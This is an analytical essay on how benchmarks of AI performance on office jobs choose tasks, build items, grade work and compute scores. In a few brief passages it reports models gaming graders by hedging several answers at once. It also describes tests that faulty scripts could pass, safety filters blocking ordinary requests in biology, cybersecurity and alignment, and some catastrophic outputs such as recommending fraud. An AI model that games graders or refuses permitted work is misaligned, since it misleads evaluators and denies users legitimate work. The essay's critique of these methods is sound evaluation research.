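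The gaps among office jobs are more useful to know about. The benchmarks cover tasks in 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 for education. They cover no tasks in six of the 22 job families. Within law, they cover lawyers heavily but include very little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which is similarly exposed to AI.

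Lawyers can be heavily covered even though Wang and colleagues found that legal work makes up only 0.3 percent of benchmark items. Lawyers have 22 tasks, so 110 well-chosen prompts would be more than enough to cover every one by Mercor's standard, and 110 prompts would be about 0.15 percent of a collection of 72,342.

Studies still disagree about whether economic value drives the choice of tasks. Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks from occupations with a large total wage bill, and concludes that AI researchers are tackling the largest labor markets first. Wang and colleagues see little connection between benchmarks and economic value. Part of the difference is probably due to Mercor's selection of benchmarks, since it preferred economically realistic ones and capped the number per job family to keep programming tests from dominating. A benchmark that picks occupations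 by total wages, as GDPval does, would also produce Mercor's pattern automatically.

Mercor is open about several ways in which its choices bias the results:

- Any benchmark missing from the list makes coverage look lower than it is.
- The cap per job family understates coverage where benchmarks are most plentiful, as in software engineering.
- The list leaves out benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered, so a task that AI does well can appear as untested.

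All three lower coverage, and the five-prompt minimum lowers it further. Mercor raises coverage by exempting its own APEX benchmarks, whose private prompts it can read, from the requirement that benchmarks have at least 25 public tasks. It also used only the APEX benchmarks to check the model's tags against human experts' tags.

Mercor supplies experts to AI developers, so it could sell their services for the work it identifies as untested. The company therefore benefits from a low estimate of coverage, and most of its methodological choices lead toward one. This is not a reason to dismiss the figures, especially since Mercor calls them provisional.

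### Choosing what workers want to delegate

Wages don't show which parts of a job people would like help with. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used workers' preferences to choose tasks. It started from WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would want an AI agent to take over each O*NET task in their own occupation.

The researchers kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and chose 35. From those occupations, they kept duties that also rated above 3, that an agent could do digitally and that a grader could evaluate. Experts then turned the duties into 130 test tasks, half of them in an easier set. The paper's contrast with benchmarks based on economic value tends to obscure the role of wages in this selection.

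The choice of duties affects what a benchmark tests. For reporters, checking reference materials for facts was a high-rated duty. In the corresponding JobBench task, the agent receives several years of water-quality data and federal guidance, and must work out which communities are at risk and prepare an editorial package. Li and colleagues compare this with a GDPval task in which the model edits a story from a prepared packet of sources. The contrast is fair for these two tasks, but one task can't represent the roughly 30 that GDPval has for each occupation.

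The strongest of 36 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9 percent on JobBench's main set, while models scored above 70 on GDPval in the same paper's comparison. Little of this gap can be attributed to the choice of duties, because JobBench also gives agents conflicting sources and grades them by a stricter, all-or-nothing method. In one respect, though, JobBench made the test easier, by keeping a task only if its trial agents together had met more than 90 percent of the task's grading requirements. This would have removed work that no agent could do at all.

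JobBench is suited to measuring whether agents can take over duties that workers would gladly give up. It is a poor measure of how much of an occupation an agent could do, because it leaves out the tasks workers want to keep. It also does not show whether AI will help workers or replace them, although Li and colleagues present it as a move from replacement to enhancement. A reporter may be delighted to stop checking documents, but the publisher decides whether to use the saved time for more reporting or to employ fewer reporters.

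### Choosing the most valuable domains

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, rejects occupational sampling altogether. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from GDP shares or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can make good use of the most capable models. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 domains:

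- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering, cybersecurity and biology
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- AI alignment and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI research that improves AI systems

They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate are two of the three largest sectors in GDPval.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks from 14 specialized data companies, or about 19 tasks per domain. Most domains have a single supplier. Chakra, for example, provided all the legal tasks, so the legal score depends heavily on one company's idea of hard legal work.

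At the launch in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0 percent, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores do not mean that AI can do only a fifth of valuable work, or no legal work. The builders wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, because a test can't rank models that all pass it. By default, the finance and legal tasks also give no credit for partly correct work. Some models lose further points because their safety filters block requests in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. These blocks make the models less useful in those fields but are only weak evidence of what they are able to do.

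Choosing hard tasks in a few demanding fields is a sensible way to compare the strongest new models, because a sample of ordinary jobs would include many tasks on which the leading models hardly differ. GDPx also left models plenty of room to improve when it came out. The claim that its fields are the most valuable is less secure, because it rests on a forecast of where AI revenue will come from, whereas GDPval's selection rule uses published wages that anyone can check. If the forecast is wrong and the revenue comes from millions of small savings in ordinary offices, GDPx will have tested the wrong work for its purpose.

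### Keeping occupations but dropping the wage ranking

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers industries whose work is not physical, as defined with reference to two government occupation lists, O*NET and the Standard Occupational Classification. It doesn't select occupations by wages. It groups them by the software workflows they involve, which gives 55 subfields in 13 industry clusters. More than 250 industry experts helped build the benchmark, which passed 1,000 tasks in 2026 and is still growing.

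This arrangement suits a search for blind spots because a small profession with its own specialized software can have a subfield, even if its total wages would never put it in GDPval's top five. However, an average across subfields has no economic meaning, since a subfield with few workers can count as much as one with many.

SemiAnalysis groups Agents' Last Exam with GDPval as a benchmark that picks its domains by GDP share or by O*NET. Only the O*NET part fits Agents' Last Exam. Agents' Last Exam also shows that a benchmark based on occupational sampling can be hard. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the main combinations of model and harness fully passed an average of less than 1 percent of the hardest tier. The figure in the June version was 2.6 percent. Since leading models improved over those months, the drop presumably reflects changes to the tasks or to the set of systems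 tested.

Scores on the public tasks are much higher. Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed to the benchmark, reports on its *Agents' Last Exam* page that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent of 147 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2 percent. These scores are for individual leading models on tasks of mixed difficulty, while the figure below 1 percent is an average over many systems on only the hardest tasks.

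The same two models were also on the GDPx launch leaderboard, where Opus 5.5 scored 12.0 percent and Astra scored 9.6 percent. Opus 5.5 was ahead on both benchmarks, but each model scored more than three times as high on Agents' Last Exam as on GDPx. The scores differed far more between benchmarks than between models.

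## Turning a job task into a test item

O*NET doesn't provide the details needed to attempt a task or grade the result. To test the lawyers' task "Analyze the probable outcomes of cases, using knowledge of legal precedents," a benchmark designer has to supply a case, a client with something at stake, the relevant documents, a deadline and a format, such as a two-page memo. Graders also need a way to tell a good memo from a bad one. Each of these choices affects how hard the test is. A memo on an unpaid invoice and one on a novel patent dispute would both count toward the same task statement.

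### One GDPval item

A GDPval item consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a work product that an expert made in response. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the OpenAI post that launched the benchmark, gives an example. The model is asked to act as a manufacturing engineer at a plant that builds cable-spooling trucks for underground mines. Workers test each truck by winding a big spool of cable onto it and off again, twice. The test is risky, clutters the work area, and takes two people, one of them to turn the spool. The manager wants a fixture that would let one person run the test.

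The post does not name an O*NET statement for this item. A phrase as short as "design production equipment" would cover it, whereas the request runs to more than 300 words. Most of those words settle questions that a task statement leaves open:

| Open question | Answer in the item |
|---|---|
| Who wants the work, and why? | A manager who wants a two-person test to need only one |
| What source material is there? | One PDF with the drum's size, design information and an outline for the work product |
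| What should the engineer hand over? | A PDF that summarizes the design, with snapshots of a 3D model |
| Where does the job stop? | At a preliminary concept, since stress, strength and cost calculations are separate tasks |
| When is it due? | No deadline, only a date (June 2025) |
| What counts as success? | Experts in the occupation compare the result with the item writer's own design |

The assignment is believable, but the manager has already done part of the engineer's job by noticing that the test wastes labor, choosing a fixture as the remedy, and separating the concept from the calculations. Nobody will build the fixture, so a design that would tip over with a full spool could still win if the graders overlooked the flaw.

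### Experience first, O*NET second

According to Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval's experts based items on work from their own careers rather than expanding O*NET statements, and the project then matched each item to O*NET tasks for the occupation. O*NET guided the choice of occupations and provided a check on breadth.

This order is probably better because an accountant who writes from recent experience can include rules and software newer than the last O*NET survey, and nobody has to guess what a vague statement means in practice. But the items are not a random sample of an occupation's work. The contributors, at least five per occupation, presumably chose which past assignments to adapt, and an assignment that produced a tidy file is much easier to adapt than a month of negotiation.

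Matching an item to a task statement shows that they concern similar work, but not that the item is typical of that work. Experts rated the public items 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation. That is reassuring, but an item had to seem representative to pass review.

### Writers and reviewers

The item writers average 14 years of experience, with a minimum of four. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10 percent of applicants, who had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Most were based in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so some items may draw on work done outside the United States, even though the occupation list is American.

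Each item then went through several checks:

1. An OpenAI model flagged items that did not fit the occupation, involved little computer work, looked like five minutes' work or lacked files. Experts could overrule it.
2. A generalist confirmed that the item followed the project's rules.
3. A reviewer from the occupation judged whether the item was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided.
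4. Another expert worked with the writer until the item met the project's standard.

Each item had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The third check removes impossible items, but it also favors self-contained work. If an assignment depends on a phone call to the client, the writer has to include the client's answer in the request or drop the item.

Graders later rated 89 percent of the public items as well specified, 8 percent as underspecified and 3 percent as overspecified. Patwardhan and colleagues use "well specified" to mean that the instructions are about as clear and detailed as real ones. They seem to overestimate how clear managers' instructions are, since they acknowledge that professionals often have to work out the context of a task for themselves.

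### Hours and dollar values

The writer of each item estimates how long the work would take a professional, and reviewers from the occupation check the estimate. OpenAI multiplies the hours by the occupation's median hourly wage to get a dollar value. A ten-hour item in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour is worth $400.

| | Public subset | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 9.49 hours | 8.63 hours |
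| Median length | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Longest item | 100 hours | 605 hours |
| Mean value | $398 | $391 |
| Median value | $175 | $147 |

A few very long items raise the means, so the median better describes a typical item. Elsewhere in the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 404 minutes (just under seven hours) for the public items, and they do not reconcile the two figures.

Experts may also overestimate how long such work takes. For *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark from Mercor, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had experts complete 96 items that they had neither written nor reviewed. The work took an average of 1.37 hours, but the estimates for those items averaged 1.70 hours, about 24 percent too high. The paper reports an error of 33 percent, apparently because it compares the actual time with the estimate for the whole benchmark. If GDPval's writers made similar errors,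 this would inflate its dollar values. Using the median wage has the opposite effect, because people with 14 years' experience usually earn more.

The dollar value estimates what the labor would cost, not what the result is worth to the recipient. An hour of work on a memo is assigned the same value whether the memo stops a disastrous merger or goes unread.

### What the conversion removes

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Contributors could not submit confidential material, and if reviewers found any, the contributors replaced it with realistic fictional data. An item about a bank's loan book can therefore test whether an agent can analyze the loans, but not whether it can use the bank's loan system or keep customers' details private.

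The model also gets a single attempt, with no feedback. The request already specifies what to produce, such as a legal brief, whereas OpenAI notes that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right way to help. A GDPval task ends once the model's work is graded, so it leaves out later consequences, such as an accountant having to work all year with a spreadsheet they laid out badly in January.

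These omissions could add up to a large part of many jobs. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47 percent of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. The respondents came from Mercor's pool of experts and estimated from memory, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, a benchmark limited to core activities would leave out about half of their working time.

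### Prompts cut to 42 percent of their length

OpenAI tested the effect of one of these losses. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to an average of 42 percent of their original length, omitting details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work lower than when it had the full requests. The model had particular trouble working out the context.

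The experiment tested only one model, from 2025, on an earlier version of the public items, so its win rates are not comparable with GDPval's main results. Patwardhan and colleagues report no human attempts at the short requests, so it is unclear how much professionals' work would also have suffered. Because the short versions dropped formatting instructions, the model may have lost some comparisons for using an unexpected layout rather than for misunderstanding the job.

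GPT-5 still could not ask anyone what the client wanted, so the experiment mostly tested how well a model can guess this, which is a different skill from finding out by asking.

### Designs that restore some of the job

Three newer benchmarks supply much more material with the request. The first is Mercor's APEX-Agents. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduces the second, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. *DAYJOB* (2026), a post on tax work, presents the third, from Surge AI, which, like Mercor, provides experts and training data to AI developers.

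| Benchmark | Kind of work | Items | Source material | Top recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 240 | Simulated projects, with 166 files each on average in the original version | Gemini 4 Argon: 82.4% of attempts met every criterion |
| AA-Briefcase | Data science, product management, banking operations, heavy-industry strategy | 91 | Four projects with nearly 2,000 files | Claude Sonnet 5.5: Elo rating of 1811 |
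| DAYJOB: Tax | Eight areas of tax practice | 50 | 1,789 files, with a median of 30 per item | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 10.8% of attempts met at least 95% of the criteria |

The three newer benchmarks trade breadth for depth. Together they cover only a handful of professions, whereas GDPval covers 44 occupations with a median of one reference file per public item.

#### APEX-Agents

To build APEX-Agents, teams of professionals role-played client projects for five to ten days, with one person acting as the client. They exchanged emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts then wrote test items that an agent could complete using the project files. The agent also has simulated office software, including mail, chat and a calendar, but no web search.

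The role-play produces realistic clutter, but each item is a single prompt, with no client to answer the agent's questions. The outputs are also smaller than the setting suggests. Of the original 480 items, 422 required a message and only 58 a new or edited file. One item requires a company's price–earnings ratio to two decimal places and specifies which share price and earnings figure to use.

A September 2026 revision of APEX-Agents requires the agent to find more of the information it needs. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that some original items left choices open, and that models could raise their scores by giving several answers at once. The new version gives no credit for hedged answers and puts the missing information in emails, spreadsheets and other files, such as an old message that records a firm's preferred method.

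The agents' instructions mentioned that such information might be in communications, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when they searched. This is a more informative test of whether models look for what they need than GDPval's short prompts, because the information was there to find. It is still easier than many real assignments, in which no file contains the answer and the only way to get it is to ask.

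The top score rose from 24.0 percent in January 2026 to 68.6 percent at the September revision, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists the 82.4 percent in the table. Some of this rise comes from the new version, since Bennett and colleagues report that clearer specifications raised scores overall. On Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation with 452 items, Qwen4 Max ranks first with 59.1 percent. An APEX-Agents score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version and the tester.

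#### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase adds a project that develops over several weeks. Its files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. The work products include financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups. Artificial Analysis keeps all 91 items private so that developers cannot train on them.

Although the tasks are set in different weeks of a project, an agent does each one in a separate run and does not see its own earlier submissions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, later tasks may come with standard versions of the earlier work, which are the same for every model. This makes scores easier to compare, because one bad start cannot ruin a whole project. However, the tasks never require a model to discover in week five that its own forecast from week two was wrong. Agents have up to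 500 turns per task, but no internet access and no contact with anyone. At launch, one of the stronger models averaged about 24 minutes per task.

Finding the right files was hard even for the best models. In June 2026, the most capable group of models passed about 55 percent of the checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40 percent of those that needed five or more files. Finding files may not explain the whole gap, because checks that draw on many documents probably also require harder analysis. The leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3 percent of tasks.

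Newer models have since overtaken it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. The margins of error for the top two overlap. The ratings combine criteria with comparisons between models. They show which model is ahead but not how many tasks it completes to a professional standard.

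#### DAYJOB: Tax

DAYJOB: Tax includes problems that the client has not noticed, which are mostly missing from the other two. In one item, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. On either date, she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, which requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. But she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027, which she does not ask about. OpenAI's Astra model did not mention the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus model mentioned it every time. In another item, a client believes that its silo-services company operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows crews working in five states.

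Tax experts write these items from real workflows, and each item goes through three layers of expert review. To test initiative this way, the experts must decide in advance which unrequested points matter. The importance of the five-state problem is hard to dispute, because the company may owe taxes it doesn't know about. The importance of the condo deadline is more debatable, since both of the client's proposed dates are months before it. An adviser who raised some other useful point might get no credit for it.

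The low scores leave plenty of room for improvement but barely separate the leading models. Sonnet 5.5 came first, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, which passed 9.6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 9.2 percent. If each model attempted all 50 items five times, as the condo example suggests, first and third place differ by only four passes out of 250 attempts.

#### Conversation

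None of the three lets an agent talk to anyone, but some narrower tests do. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes τ³-Banking, in which an agent handles 97 customer-service problems and a language model plays the customer. It also lists RedlineBench, which has 140 tasks based on multi-round contract negotiations. Simulating people makes conversations easy to repeat, but a test can be only as realistic as the model playing the customer.

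### Which work an item represents

All these benchmarks sample work, and a task statement or occupation title is not enough to tell readers what the sample contains. Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark builders report four things for their items:

- the activity, such as analysis or record-keeping
- the setting, including the materials, tools and role, and the point in the workflow where the item begins
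- the work product that the next person or system needs
- the part of that product that the score actually checks

One classification sorts 12,464 O*NET task statements into 18 activities that cut across occupations. Analysis is the largest, with 1,732 statements. Teaching, coordination, advising and speaking on someone's behalf together account for about a fifth of the statements, though not necessarily of working time. These activities normally involve other people, so a benchmark without conversation will tend to miss them or test only the paperwork involved.

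Hua and colleagues analyze a GDPval item in which the model, acting as a federal grant manager, has to create a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. The item has no reference files and only names the federal regulation that applies. They classify the activity as design because the model creates the tool but never uses it to inspect an applicant. In a real grants office, the tool would also need approval and a record of who used it. The item requires neither, so the score is evidence about producing a document rather than managing grants. Hua and colleagues treat these omissions as limits on what the score means, not as defects in the test.

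Scoring can also ignore something the item asks for. The grant request requires the tool to work for all types of applicants, with an exception for conflicts of interest, but the public 54-point rubric covers neither. Experts comparing whole documents might notice if these were missing, but a grader who follows only the rubric would not.

Hua and colleagues looked for similar gaps in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor and the AI company Cognition. They read the test code for all 25 public tasks in which an agent has to connect different systems. In 13 of them, an agent could get some of the required data wrong and still pass every test. They confirmed this for two of the tasks by running faulty scripts and judged the other 11 from the code. The audit doesn't measure how often models have scored points this way.

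In one of the two tasks, the agent has to archive records from a customer-support system. A script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the system, uploaded a file with only column headings and reported zero archived tickets. In the other task, the agent has to upload a list of users. Three faulty scripts passed all six tests, including one that uploaded only the first user and one that scrambled every email address. A single added check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file caught all three.

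## Grading work products and computing a score

A test script can check whether an agent uploaded the right list of users, but not whether a legal memo is sound or a slide deck is clear. For that kind of work, benchmark builders need a human or model judge and a rule for turning the judgments into a score.

### Blind comparison by experts

GDPval uses pairwise comparison. A grader from the relevant occupation reads the request and the reference files, looks at unlabeled work products from a model and a human expert, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Graders also explain their choices in writing. A model's main score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

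For the published results, Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models on the 220 public items. Each model attempted each item three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading all seven models would have taken more than 13,800 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. Few organizations could afford to repeat this for every new model, and the obvious alternative is to use models as judges, which is cheaper.

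The comparisons were not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not edit the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders who disliked AI writing could have marked it down, perhaps without meaning to. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not report testing how often graders guessed the author.

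The researchers ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their companies' own apps, which handled files better than the developer interfaces did, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Because these conditions differed, the results partly reflect differences between products, not just between models.

In their written reasons, graders complained more about missing content and bad formatting than about wrong facts. The researchers used a model to sort these reasons and found factual errors in 2 to 3.5 percent of samples, depending on the model. For GPT-5, 2.2 percent of samples had factual errors, 5.4 percent omitted content, and 5.1 percent had broken formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that factual errors were relatively rare, which may be true, but the method counts only errors that graders noticed and mentioned, and a wrong formula in a spreadsheet is much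 harder to notice than a missing chart.

### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues give each judgment a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. For a human score H and a score A from a model judge, agreement is:

agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

The agreement score for a pair of graders is 1 if they pick the same winner, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Average agreement was 70.8 percent between human experts and 65.7 percent between human experts and OpenAI's model judge, which is based on GPT-5.

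Both figures look less impressive when compared with chance agreement, which Patwardhan and colleagues do not report. If two judges choose at random among the three scores, there are nine equally likely pairs. Three are identical and count as 1, four differ by half a point and count as 0.5, and two are opposites and count as 0, so the average is 5/9, or 55.6 percent. The human graders were therefore about 15 percentage points above chance and the model judge about 10. The five-point gap between them is a third of the human graders' advantage over chance.

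Graders agree by chance more often when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, had a win rate of 12.5 percent. Two graders who picked GPT-4o at random one time in eight and never declared a tie would agree 78 percent of the time. This helps explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. They decided against standard statistics that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, because their scores are ordered categories. But alpha has a version for ordered categories, so they could have reported it.

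The overall score can be useful even when individual graders often disagree. If one accountant prefers a short memo and another a long one, their disagreements will mostly cancel out over 1,980 comparisons. However, averaging does not remove a preference that most graders share, and adding graders does not make up for having only 220 items.

### OpenAI's published scores

The best model at launch in September 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. It therefore lost slightly more than half. OpenAI's own scores then rose quickly:

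| Model | Published | Wins or ties | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% | Experts in each occupation |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | Experts in each occupation |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | "Expert human judges" |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not named alongside the score |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not stated |
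| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated |

The GPT-5 figure comes from a table in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, which labels it "wins or ties." Patwardhan and colleagues give 39.0 percent for GPT-5 and define it as the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work better. The two numbers are so close that the paper's figure probably includes ties too, despite that definition.

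OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* attributes the 70.9 percent to human judges and calls the model the company's first to perform at or above the level of a human expert. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* does not name the graders in the sentence that reports 83.0 percent. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also gives the scores for Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7, does not name any graders either. OpenAI may well have kept using experts, but readers cannot tell. If it switched to a model judge, part of the later rise could come from that change.

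Small differences in the table mean little. If each of the 220 items counted as one independent verdict, a score of about 85 percent would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Repeated attempts and several graders would narrow that margin somewhat. OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 82.0 and 82.3 percent, slightly below the standard versions, most likely because of noise or because the extra computation no longer helps on these items.

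OpenAI then stopped featuring its own measure, the win-or-tie rate. The results in *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) include ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, but not the win-or-tie rate. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra* (September) include neither measure.

### What a win-or-tie rate leaves out

A tie counts as much as a win, so a model that is as good as the expert will score above 50 percent if graders declare any ties. If they call 20 percent of comparisons a tie, for example, the model and the expert each win 40 percent, and each has a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. This break-even score rises as ties become more common.

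Unless graders declared ties very often, however, the recent models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both beat the experts' work more often than they lost to it. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1 percent of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up over 42 percent of the total. For GPT-5.5, ties would have to exceed 69 percent.

A win over the expert's work is harder to interpret. Each item compares the model's work with one work product by the expert who wrote the request. That expert knew exactly what the request meant, but may have put less care into a benchmark item than into work for a paying client. Patwardhan and colleagues report no comparisons between two experts' work on the same item, so nobody knows how often a second competent professional would win or tie. A model that wins or ties 70 percent of the time would be only a little better than an ordinary colleague if that colleague's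 rate were 60 percent, but much better if it were 45 percent.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Models did best on items that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as items got longer. The file format mattered too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports Claude Opus 4.1's win rates from a chart in the GDPval paper: 46 percent for PDFs, 45 percent for Excel files and 48 percent for PowerPoint presentations, but only 14 percent for plain text. GPT-5 managed 22 percent on plain text. (The paper does not specify in its text whether these rates include ties.)

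Claude's lead may have depended on attractive layouts, which plain text can't show. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on aesthetics and GPT-5 on following instructions. But they warn that the plain-text items also differ from the others in occupation and task, so the format itself may not be responsible. Either way, an employer who mainly needs written answers would have learned little from Claude's overall score of 47.6 percent.

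### How bad the losses were

A model can lose a comparison because its report is slightly less thorough or because its advice would injure a patient, and the score treats both the same. To separate these cases, OpenAI took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the expert's and asked other experts from the same occupations to rate it again. They could choose from four categories:

- **Catastrophic:** harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud.
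- **Bad:** unfit for use, but not dangerous or offensive.
- **Acceptable but subpar:** usable, although the human's work was stronger.
- **Model better:** the new grader disagreed with the original verdict.

About 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 percent that were catastrophic, and 23 percent favored the model. The remaining 48 percent or so were acceptable but subpar.

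These percentages cover only the comparisons GPT-5 lost. It lost about 61 percent of them, so around 18 percent of all its work would have been unfit for use or worse, including just under 2 percent that would have been catastrophic. A firm that sent out 55 such work products without checking them could expect one catastrophe. That might be tolerable in an occupation where a typical mistake is an ugly slide, but not in nursing.

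The 23 percent of overturned verdicts should not be added to GPT-5's score, because the second group of graders saw only its losses. If they had also re-graded its wins, they would presumably have overturned some of those, and the overall score might have barely changed.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report how often the experts' losing work was bad or catastrophic, so we cannot tell from GPT-5's 2 percent whether it was more dangerous than a professional. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement does not break down failures by severity. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1 percent of its comparisons, and if the mix of failures had stayed the same, about 0.5 percent of its work would be catastrophic. But the mix could have changed in either direction. Better models may make fewer silly errors but still make subtle, expensive ones. OpenAI's estimates of how much money models could save are based on win rates and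 leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public GDPval items with model judges instead of human experts. It included the results in its overall Intelligence Index until version 5.0 and now publishes them separately. The two versions share their items but differ in nearly everything else:

| | GDPval, 2025 paper | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
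| Opponent | A human expert's work | Another model's work |
| Attempts per item | Three | One |
| Judges | Three experts for each attempt | One of three models for each comparison |
| Harness | Company apps or a developer interface, depending on the model | The same open-source harness for every model |
| Score | Share of wins or ties | Elo rating, with a tie as half a win |

The harness, Stirrup, gives each model a fresh Linux environment with the reference files and up to 250 turns. The model can search the web, fetch pages, run code and, if it accepts images, view pictures. It then submits its files or gives up with a short explanation. Using the same harness for every model removes one of the problems with OpenAI's launch results. Stirrup may still suit some models better than others, and people who use a model through its maker's own product may get better or worse work than the rating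 suggests.

For each comparison, the system draws one judge from a panel of three: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, labeled A and B at random. Documents are provided as both text and images, so the judge can see their layout as well as read them. Gemini judges every comparison that involves audio or video files.

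A single judge from the panel decides each comparison, so the other judges cannot outvote a strange verdict. Any bias in one judge affects about a third of the results instead of all of them.

Artificial Analysis first compares each model with a wide range of others to get a rough rating, and then concentrates on pairs with similar ratings. Comparing the best and worst models adds little information because the same model almost always wins.

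### From comparisons to Elo ratings

An Elo rating summarizes these results in one number per model. Chess federations use the same idea to rate players who have never met. On the conventional scale, the expected score of model A against model B is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Artificial Analysis uses a statistical procedure to find the ratings that best fit all the comparisons.

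The expected score depends only on the gap between two ratings, so Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866. Its 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)), or about 0.82. If there were no ties, Opus 5.5 would win roughly 82 of 100 comparisons between the two.

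The gaps at the top are much smaller:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | 1866 | ±26 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (max effort) | 1857 | ±25 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max effort) | 1838 | ±23 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (extra-high effort) | 1836 | ±22 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 1830 | ±27 |
| 7 | Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |

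Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by nine points, which gives it an expected score of only 51 percent against that model. The margins of error of the first six entries all overlap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, is effectively tied with the leader on this benchmark.

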